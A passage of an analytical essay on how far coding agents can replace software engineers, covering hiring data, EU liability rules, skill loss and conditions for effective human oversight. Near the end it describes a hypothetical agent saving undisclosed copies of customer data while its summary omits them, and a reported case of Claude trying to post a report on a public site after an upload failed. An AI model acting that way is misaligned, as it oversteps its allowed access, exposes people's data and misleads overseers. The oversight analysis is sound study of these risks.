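They conclude that more capable models alone will not remove the need for software engineers, and that even instant, perfect execution would change little. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

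There is strong evidence that AI compresses execution, but the line between executing and deciding is not clear. Narayanan and Kapoor count design as execution. Yet when an agent designs the emailed export link so that it never expires, it also decides who can see the invoices. In interactive sessions, Claude already makes about 30% of the planning decisions. Agents can therefore take over some decisions while executing a task, without anyone choosing to delegate them.

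Agents have also become good at gathering context for themselves. When a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster, with no plan for solving the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally take two to three days.

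In an experiment published in April 2026, Claude agents planned their own research on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The experiment therefore supports the claim that deciding is harder to automate than executing, but only in the narrow sense of choosing the problem and how to score it.

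The claim that people will always move on to harder decisions has less support. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that this can continue indefinitely because software keeps growing more complex. But more complexity guarantees only that there will be hard decisions, and agents may make those better than people too. If an agent became better than the invoicing company's managers at choosing next quarter's features, the managers would gain nothing by moving on to harder decisions unless they knew something the agent didn't.

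Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about delivery combines two reasons why people still do it, which are that models are unreliable and that someone has to be accountable. Better models can remove the first, which is a limit on capability, even though Narayanan and Kapoor say capability isn't what has kept AI out of deciding and delivering. The second can last as long as people insist on accountability. As evidence that people still slow delivery, they point out that developers using agents released only 30% more software. But the autonomous agents in that dataset couldn't publish releases, so it can't show what happens when a company lets agents do so.

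Some companies now give agents much of the delivery work. On the OpenAI team, agents opened pull requests, answered comments, repaired failed builds and merged the changes, and asked for a person only when they needed judgment. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. That engineer could still take responsibility for the fixes, but can't have known each one as well as someone who had spent four years writing them.

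### Code that no person has read

StrongDM sells software that controls who can reach a company's servers and databases. In July 2025 it formed a small team with the rule that people must not write or review code. Willison described the team's method on his weblog in February 2026. People write specifications, along with scenarios that describe what a user should be able to do. The team hides the scenarios from the coding agents so that the agents can't write code just to pass them. Models then estimate how often the program would satisfy the user. For testing, the team had agents build working copies of outside services such as Slack and Jira.

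The OpenAI team made human code review optional. In five months, the team merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the product grew to around a million lines of code. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code that agents had copied from one part of the program to another. They later wrote down their standards and had agents do the cleanup.

In the conference talk *Complexity and Creativity in Software Engineering*, Mortimer (2026) argues that all code is becoming "write-only" and that engineering leaders should put their effort into detailed tests instead of reading code line by line. Paxton recommends a compromise in which agents review the code and a person reads the agents' report to judge whether the change was worth making.

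These practices differ from what Narayanan and Kapoor call vibe coding, in which a user tells an agent what to build and barely evaluates the result. They cite a study of real sessions in which vibe-coded commits introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The participants chose to join that study, so the difference may be larger or smaller elsewhere. StrongDM's engineers also don't read the code, but they put a lot of work into testing what it does.

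If StrongDM's method works, people can answer for software without a deep understanding of its code. They still need to understand its behaviour. Hidden scenarios check only situations that a person or agent has considered, and security software often fails in others. The copied services can also differ from the real ones, as the emulator of the payment service Finix did. Neither company's account includes a count of the faults users found after release, so there is no way to compare these methods with ordinary review.

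Narayanan and Kapoor say the well-known cases of poorly supervised agents made the news because they are unusual. They also say that nobody has good data on whether such use is growing, especially for high-stakes work. In LeadDev's survey, 43% of organisations did not require people to review all AI-generated code. That figure includes companies that review nearly all of it, but it suggests that shipping some unread code is common.

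### The case for full automation

The argument that people won't keep these tasks rests largely on how quickly agents have improved at completing whole projects. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. The projects took human professionals an average of about 29 hours. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the work the client originally paid for. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about double its figure for Claude Opus 5.5.

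This result is strong evidence against the idea that agents are good only at code with clear tests, since nobody can write an automated test for whether an animation looks professional. But clients had already written the briefs, the benchmark leaves out projects that require talking to the client, and people decide which results are acceptable. The index therefore measures how well agents carry out work that people have already specified, including work that takes some taste. A buyer who used the agent for all 240 projects would still have to find the 59% that fall short, which takes some knowledge of architecture or animation.

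Anthropic's figures for its own research have risen even faster. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents, and had Claude investigate how people and AI did each kind of task. A separate Claude then graded the level of automation. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that the share of work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The odds of Claude leading grew at least 35-fold in those six months, to 26 to 74. If the odds grew 35-fold again over the next six months, the share would reach about 92% by February 2027.

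That calculation extrapolates from only two points. Work that Claude leads also still has a human supervisor. The level above it, where AI works without any human involvement, was at zero in August, so there is no trend yet to extrapolate for the change that would remove people from the work.

In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 2028 goal includes human supervision, so meeting it would leave at least one human role in place.

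The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects faster change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used a milestone they call Automated Coder, which a leading AI company reaches when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two later milestones, on the assumption that nobody substantially slows development on purpose:

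- A Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. At roughly this point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculate from it that AI alone was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

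The forecast is plausible because better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic adds that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. On this view, research taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. An argument based on what agents can't do in 2026 could therefore be out of date within a year.

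The evidence behind the dates is thin. Much of the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, with central dates from February 2027 to mid 2028. Several of those methods extrapolate recent trends that might not last. The group's forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. Large revisions are a sign of uncertainty, but all three updates in 2026 moved the dates earlier.

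Even if the dates are right, reaching the first two milestones would not mean that people had nothing left to do. Suppose a company can produce 10 units of software with agents alone, 4 with engineers alone and 15 with both. It would rather lose the engineers than the agents, so it has reached the Automated Coder milestone, but dismissing the engineers would still cut its output by a third. Reaching the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone wouldn't rule out a role for people either, because the comparison is with people who have no AI.

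With Top-Expert-Dominating AI, agents would by definition do virtually all of these tasks at least as well as people. They would also need less help with unwritten knowledge, because they could interview a customer better than an analyst can. People would then keep tasks mainly because somebody has to be accountable for them, or because people chose not to hand over certain decisions.

### Who answers for software now

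Narayanan and Kapoor say that liability laws and industry regulation already do much to keep people accountable. The main European rules hold companies responsible for their products but don't require a person to read the code.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity.

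This kind of liability protects the role of human reviewers less than it appears to. If an app recommends a dangerous insulin dose, its maker is liable whether or not engineers reviewed the code. The maker therefore has an incentive to reduce defects as cheaply as possible, which favours agents if they catch more faults per euro than people do. The directive also covers only harm to natural persons and excludes damage to data used for professional purposes. If the invoicing company corrupted a business customer's records, the claim would probably depend on the contract between them.

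The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as connected devices and installed software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties, including a security risk assessment and a process for handling vulnerabilities, begin on 11 December 2027. A named person must then sign a declaration, on the manufacturer's behalf, that the product meets the requirements. A service that runs entirely in a web browser is largely outside the act, but the act would cover the invoicing company's phone app.

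Rules in aviation, medicine and finance go further and give particular tasks to people.

| Field | Rule | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | DO-178C, a standard that US and EU regulators accept | For the most critical software, 30 of 71 objectives need a check by someone other than the developer, or by a tool that is equivalent |
| Medical devices in the EU | Medical Device Regulation, applied since May 2021 | A qualified person must ensure that the manufacturer checks a device's conformity before release |
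| Automated trading in the EU | Delegated Regulation 2017/589, applied since January 2018 | A person chosen by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update |
| Payment cards | PCI DSS 4.0.1, an industry standard | Where a company reviews code by hand, someone other than the author must review it and management must approve it |

Both the aviation and the card rules allow tools to do some of the checking. An aviation tool that replaces a human check needs evidence that it is reliable, which is hard to provide for a language model whose output varies. The card standard sets conditions for manual reviews but also accepts other methods. A company in either field could reduce human reading without a change in the law if it had good enough tools.

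Since 2004, contributors to the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, have added a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. It certifies that they have the right to submit the code under its licence, not that the code works. The project's newer guidelines on AI forbid agents from adding the line, because only a person can make that legal statement. The guidelines also make the person who submits a change responsible for reviewing all the AI-generated code in it.

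### Whether a signature requires understanding

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes how people can be held responsible for systems they barely control. She compares these people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the person nearest the failure takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

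One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had acted on what the panel showed.

A release manager who reads only an agent's report could be in the same position. If the agent reports that all permission checks passed, but it misunderstood the permission rule when it wrote those checks, she has no reason to stop the release. If customers then receive each other's invoices, the company can blame her because she signed off on it.

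But a signature can mean something even if the person who signs hasn't read the code. A release manager can know which cases the tests cover, how much damage a fault could do and how quickly the company can undo the release. She can ask for more evidence or refuse to sign. Her signature then expresses a judgment about the evidence, if she has the time to make one and can refuse without harming her career.

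Some rules protect those conditions. The EU's medical rules require relevant expertise and forbid manufacturers from disadvantaging the responsible person for doing the job properly. Its trading rules require compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the signer's name and position but doesn't require that person to know anything about the software. Companies can therefore comply by having one employee sign declarations for products that other people, or only agents, understand.

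## Employment and the supply of people able to supervise

Signing off on a release involves judgment only if the signer has learned to judge software. Most people have learned this in junior jobs, by making small fixes, such as repairing an export button, and having a senior colleague critique their code. The supply of people able to supervise therefore depends partly on whether companies still hire for those jobs and whether people who learn with AI acquire the same skills.

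### Who companies still hire

The number of people in US software work is still growing, but slowly. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, used the government's monthly household survey to count "coders", meaning people in occupations where programming is an important skill. Their number grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and has grown by about 1% a year since.

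The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts developers, who help decide what to build, separately from programmers, who mostly write code to someone else's design. In 2025 it counted 1,687,890 developers and 92,230 programmers in the US, according to Raymond and Dillon (2026), *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that programming jobs were shrinking long before coding agents existed.

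Most of the slowdown has been among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million people a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups where a model could help most and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in those two groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

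The exposed occupations also include accountants and customer service staff, and the gap is almost the same size when computer occupations are excluded. An earlier version of the study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported that employment among developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compared companies instead of occupations, using the online résumés of about 62 million people at 285,000 US companies. It counted a company as an AI adopter if the company had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Within six quarters, junior employment at adopters fell by roughly 8–10% relative to other companies, while senior employment kept rising. Junior employment fell because adopters hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. Brynjolfsson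 and colleagues found the same in the payroll data, where young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave their employer.

Slower hiring can shrink a workforce quickly. At the large companies in Raymond and Dillon's study, an average of 1.8% of workers left each month in 2021–22. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring would lose about a fifth of its staff in a year without laying anyone off.

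### Whether AI is the cause

Before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, US interest rates had been rising since March and technology companies were ending their pandemic hiring boom. A change in tax law that year had also made companies spread the deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over several years.

Some economists think interest rates explain the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI does. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied that rates affect employment overall but don't explain why entry-level jobs declined most. Their August update tests this and other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows the change in employment at ages 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth.

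| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Adjusting for interest rates doesn't change the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. Something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that degrees teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

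Pandemic over-hiring explains part of the fall. Relative to other jobs, AI-exposed jobs for young people gained about 13 points by mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain, and the remaining 17 took these jobs below their 2018–19 level.

The payroll sample may also overstate the problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll sample and two points in a large national survey. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, which matter most for software, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them.

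Crane and Soto tested the over-hiring explanation in another way. If software companies were simply shrinking after a boom, they should cut coders and other staff in similar proportions. So they calculated how many coders there would be if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. Compared with that estimate, growth in coder employment has slowed by about three percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release, which adds up to roughly 500,000 jobs over three years. Many of the people who would have filled those jobs presumably found other work.

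The timing and robustness of this result are less convincing. The gap between actual and expected coder employment widened mainly from mid-2024, which fits the spread of AI, but a formal statistical test placed the break in June 2022. When the economists used a narrower or wider definition of "coder", about half the estimates lost statistical significance.

Raymond and Dillon have the best evidence on cause. They studied 5,425 large companies that already used GitHub's system for managing code. GitHub launched the business version of Copilot in January 2023, and its sales staff offered it to each company at a contract review. The review dates had been set before the launch, so companies with early reviews tended to adopt Copilot earlier for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Interest rates and the tax change affected companies with early and late reviews alike.

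Within a year, a review raised the share of companies using Copilot by 19.3 percentage points and lowered technical hiring by about 8%. If Copilot caused the whole fall, hiring dropped by about 36% at the companies that adopted it because of the review. Much of this drop was among junior software engineers, whose hiring fell by about 45%. Hiring didn't measurably change for systems and infrastructure roles, which involve less coding, or for accountants and financial analysts. A simple comparison would have shown higher hiring at companies that used Copilot, because growing companies were more likely to buy it.

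The estimates are very imprecise. Technical hiring could have fallen by anywhere from 3% to 65%, and hiring of junior engineers by anywhere from 1% to 85%. The data end in June 2025 and mostly reflect autocomplete and chat rather than agents. People whom these companies didn't hire may also have found jobs elsewhere. Even so, the study makes it likely that AI is one cause of the fall in junior hiring.

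SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen slightly less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed fifth (0.85 points). But the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a computing graduate who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed developer. A graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed there.

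### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Some companies have blamed layoffs on AI, but their explanations are unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the best-known software layoffs of early 2026 and found other causes each time. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs and attributed the cuts to AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs after an activist investor demanded savings. The press linked 3,000 job cuts at Intuit to AI, but the company's chief executive denied any connection.

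Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if automation was a reason. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 affected workers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may have reasons to leave the box empty. But in one survey they cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI because it sounds better than financial trouble.

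These cases show that AI wasn't the only cause, but it may still have played a part. A company under financial pressure may cut developers rather than salespeople because it expects agents to replace them. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% because of AI they were already using. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that executives believe the hype. Even so, the people dismissed lost their jobs because of what their employers expected from AI. If those expectations were wrong, the companies may also have dismissed people they need to check the agents' work.

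Cheaper software could create more jobs in the longer term. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that earlier gains in programming productivity created jobs because people bought so much more software. If agents halve the labour needed for each feature, employment grows only if customers buy more than twice as many features. In the GitHub data, developers using all three generations of AI tools made only 30% more releases, although demand can take years to respond. More software jobs also wouldn't necessarily mean more junior jobs.

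### Where the next supervisors would come from

A shortage of junior hires takes years to become a shortage of supervisors. Suppose a company has 50 senior developers and loses five a year. It hires ten juniors a year, and half of them become senior developers five years later, so the number of seniors stays at 50. If the company cuts junior hiring by 45%, that number doesn't change for five years. After that, fewer than three juniors a year become senior. If a tenth of the seniors keep leaving each year, the company has about 35 of them ten years after promotions fall, and eventually fewer than 28.

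The company could hire experienced people from its competitors, but that doesn't help if the competitors have all cut junior hiring too. It may also need fewer supervisors by then, because better agents make fewer mistakes. But it has to decide on junior hiring about five years before it knows how many supervisors it will need.

A shortage of junior jobs may also put students off computing, even though those choosing a subject now will graduate into the job market of about 2030. The economist Richard Freeman described a cycle among engineers in the 1970s in which few jobs led to few students, then to a shortage of engineers some years later, which again attracted too many students. Students who avoid computing now will have chosen correctly if agents take over most of the remaining roles by 2030, but otherwise companies will be short of both experienced developers and people to train.

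### Losing the skill that supervision needs

People who do get the jobs may not learn what their predecessors learned. When Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers, some described what the company calls a "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires checking its work, which takes coding skill, and people may lose that skill by letting Claude do the coding.

One engineer explained that people used to learn the whole system while debugging hard problems, because they read a lot of documentation and code that turned out to be irrelevant to the problem. Claude goes straight to the fault, so the engineer doesn't see the rest of the system. At the invoicing company, a developer who had once spent a day tracing a wrong total through the currency code would know where to look when the export showed euros as cents.

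Experience also helps people recognise mistakes that look plausible. A security engineer said Claude had proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", as a talented junior might, and that only someone with experience would have seen the problem. A senior engineer said they would worry more about losing skills if they were earlier in their career, but they had learned to program without AI and knew what a right answer should look like.

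Their colleagues disagreed. One admitted to losing skills but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to". Others compared agents to high-level programming languages, which freed most programmers from managing memory by hand. But people still need to check agents' work, while hardly anybody needs to check the output of a compiler, which translates code by fixed rules and rarely makes a mistake.

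The interviews, held in August 2025, weren't anonymous, and the participants worked for the company that sells the tool. They show what engineers feared, but they didn't measure whether anyone's skill had declined.

Aviation has dealt with skill loss from automation for longer than software has. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft handling were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. Those who kept following the flight mentally while the automation was flying seemed to retain these skills better. If programming is similar, developers may remember how to write a loop but lose the ability to notice that a program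 is doing the wrong thing, which they would need to supervise agents.

### Experiments on learning to code with AI

Anthropic ran a randomised experiment on how AI affects learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

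The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, with the largest difference on questions about debugging. The AI group finished the work about two minutes sooner, which could have been chance, and some in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. People working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them some of what the quiz covered.

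Scores varied widely within the AI group, depending on how people used the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | Average quiz score |
|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | Below 40% |
| Started alone, then handed over more and more | Below 40% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | Below 40% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 65% or higher |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 65% or higher |
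| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 65% or higher |

People who asked only about concepts were also the second fastest, behind those who delegated everything. But each row covers only two to seven people, and they chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better or more curious programmers.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes an experiment that avoids that problem by assigning the approach. Nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI. Compared with the no-AI group, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions but 17% worse in an exam without it. The hint-giving version improved practice even more and largely avoided the harm. How people use AI seems to matter in itself,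 and teachers or employers can influence it.

Beginners can have AI write code for them without learning less. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, some of whom could use an early OpenAI code generator. Those with the generator completed more of the exercises and did no worse when they had to modify code by hand. They also did slightly better on a test a week later, though the difference could have been due to chance. The lessons had them modify code by hand after each writing task, which may have protected their learning.

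None of these experiments used a modern agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the assistant they tested, because people take less part in the work. The experiments also tested people soon after they had learned something new, so the results are little evidence of what happens to an experienced developer after three years of delegating.

### Teaching supervision directly

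Future supervisors may not need to write much code, just as a conductor can hear a wrong note from an oboe without being able to play one. If so, companies and universities should teach specification, testing and review from the start, instead of hoping that people pick them up while programming.

Participants in the meetings that Roychoudhury and colleagues summarise wanted engineers to learn to weigh conflicting evidence from tests, specifications and code, and to know a field such as finance or health care. An engineer who understands bookkeeping may notice missing invoice numbers sooner than a better programmer who doesn't. The proposal is based on expert opinion, not measured results from students.

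*CS1-LLM* (Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) describes a first programming course that used AI from the beginning. It spent less time on writing code from scratch and more on explaining code, testing it and dividing problems into pieces. Students built larger projects than beginners usually do and said they liked learning this way. But there was no comparison class, and no test of whether these students were better than others at finding faults in an agent's work.

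There is some evidence that people can improve at supervision with practice. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants found more hidden faults after seeing how their first solutions had done. A company could provide such feedback by planting faults in agents' changes and telling reviewers afterwards what they had missed. Part of a supervisor's job is finding the cause of a fault, so the weak debugging scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment are a reason to keep some hands-on programming. Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve a problem by hand to stay in practice, even when they know Claude could do it.

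Training of either kind costs more than it used to. Garicano and Rayo argue in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025) that apprentices have traditionally done routine work in exchange for training. Suppose a junior developer costs the invoicing company €50,000 a year and does routine work that would otherwise cost €35,000. The company pays €15,000 for a year of training. Once an agent can do the same routine work for €5,000, the same year of training costs it €45,000. The company recovers that money only if the developer stays, and a competitor that trains nobody can afford to offer a higher salary.

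## Whether the remaining roles amount to effective oversight

A company could have a person in every one of these roles and still have nobody who would notice an agent doing something dangerous. Nobody designed the roles as a system of supervision. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in automated plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate what they can, which can leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support in doing them.

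### What makes oversight effective

Effective oversight is supervision by people who can see what matters, understand it, and act in time to change the outcome. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and they ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

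- **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives nobody causal power.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it out. This takes attention, so someone whose job is so dull that their mind wanders doesn't meet the condition.
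- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk and weighs it sensibly against other people's interests.

In their view, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. A release manager who could not have known about a fault would therefore not be morally responsible for it, even if she had approved the release. Oversight can also be more or less effective, and how effective it needs to be depends on the stakes. She needs to know far less to approve a new button colour than a new permission rule.

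*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act turns similar ideas into law. It requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must usually confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Sterz and colleagues find that these rules cover power, knowledge and self-control but barely address intentions, because the law deals with what people do.

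Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, so it doesn't cover most software that agents write. The European Commission's *Article 6* defines high-risk systems as AI in products that need an outside safety assessment and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Invoicing software, for example, is in neither group. If an agent wrote a program that used AI to rank job applicants, Article 14 would cover the people who supervise the ranking, but not whoever supervised the agent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, lawmakers in 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for products.

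### How each role measures up

The ratings below are rough judgments of how well the people who build the invoice export meet the four conditions. A company with more time or better tools would score higher.

| Role | Power to change the outcome | Access to the facts | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Strong before work starts, weaker later | Good on what customers need, poor on what the agent built | Good, since writers set their own pace | Usually good |
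| Decomposition | Strong before work starts | Good on how pieces connect, poor on what happens inside them | Good | Usually good |
| Acceptance testing | Strong | Good on what users see, poor on everything else | Fair, but a long run of passes breeds carelessness | Mixed when a deadline is close |
| Code review | Strong | Best in principle, poor when there is too much to read | Weak under a long queue | Mixed, since reviewers have their own features to finish |
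| Integration and release | Strongest, since it is the last point before customers | Good on the running system, mostly second-hand on the change | Fair, and poor at night during an outage | Mixed, since delays also bring blame |

Every role has real power at some point, and most of the weak scores are for access to the facts, which are also spread across people. The release manager can stop the export, but the reviewer may be the person who has seen a strange line of code. Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness for a single person, so a team meets their conditions only if what one person sees reaches the person who can act on it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of AI agents from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) conclude that oversight is as much a problem of communication between people as of control over machines.

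### An argument that the roles are enough

A company doesn't need every role to be perfect. The case for relying on them rests on four premises:

1. People set the intent, meaning what the software is for and what it must not do.
2. Any serious departure from that intent shows up in something they inspect.
3. The people inspecting it have the time and understanding to recognise the departure.
4. They can stop it, and they will.

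If all four hold, a serious departure reaches customers only when somebody knowingly lets it through.

The premise about intent is the safest, since people make most of the planning decisions in interactive sessions and compare what agents do with what they wanted. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. These developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for.

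But intent covers only the questions somebody has thought about. The invoicing company's managers have decided who may export invoices but have never discussed what else the export should leave on the company's servers. If the export leaves something there, it doesn't contradict any instruction, so people can recognise it as a departure only if they come across it and see that it is wrong.

### A copy that nobody asked about

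Suppose an agent builds the export as the company specified. When a customer presses the button, the program builds the file in the background, emails a link, and deletes the file after seven days. The agent's summary describes the query, the file writer, the permission check and the expiry date. Every statement in it is true, and all the tests pass.

The program also saves a second copy of each file in a folder meant for logs, the records that programs keep of their own activity. The agent may have added this to help someone investigate failed downloads, which is a sensible aim, but the summary doesn't mention the copies. They never expire, and every engineer at the company can read the folder. When a client later asks the company to erase her address, staff delete it from the database, but it remains in eleven old exports.

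The person who wrote the specification compares the result with the text, which doesn't mention copies. The seven-day rule applies to the file behind the link, and that file does disappear. The designer knows that the file writer passes a file to the email sender, but the copy stays inside the file writer, so it doesn't affect any connection between pieces. The tester opens the export in the accountant's spreadsheet program, finds every zero in place and confirms that the link stops working on the eighth day.

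The release manager turns the feature on for 1% of customers and sees normal speeds and no complaints. If customers make 10,000 exports a month at two megabytes each, the copies add 20 gigabytes of storage a month. At two cents per gigabyte, that raises the monthly bill by 40 cents, which is too little for anyone to investigate.

Only the code reviewer has a good chance of noticing, because the change contains the instruction to save the copy. If reviewers have time to read 14% of the code and would question this line half the time they saw it, the chance of catching it is 7%. That chance would be much higher if they read the riskiest code first, since code that stores customer data would rank near the top. Even then, saving something to a log folder looks routine unless the reviewer knows who can open the folder and how long files stay there.

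All five people check whether the export does what it should, but none of them is responsible for finding out what else it does. A data protection officer who listed every place where the company keeps personal data would probably find the copies, but many small companies don't have one, and the list might be a year old.

Wu and colleagues point out that an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose secrets by reading a file, without leaving a trace in the resulting program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. If the report had been published, a reviewer reading Claude's code afterwards would have found nothing wrong with the code.

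The best protection here is to limit what the agent and its program can reach. If the export program can write only to one storage area that erases everything after seven days, the extra copies disappear on time whether or not anyone knows about them. Many developers want such limits. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, in more than half of the answers they asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

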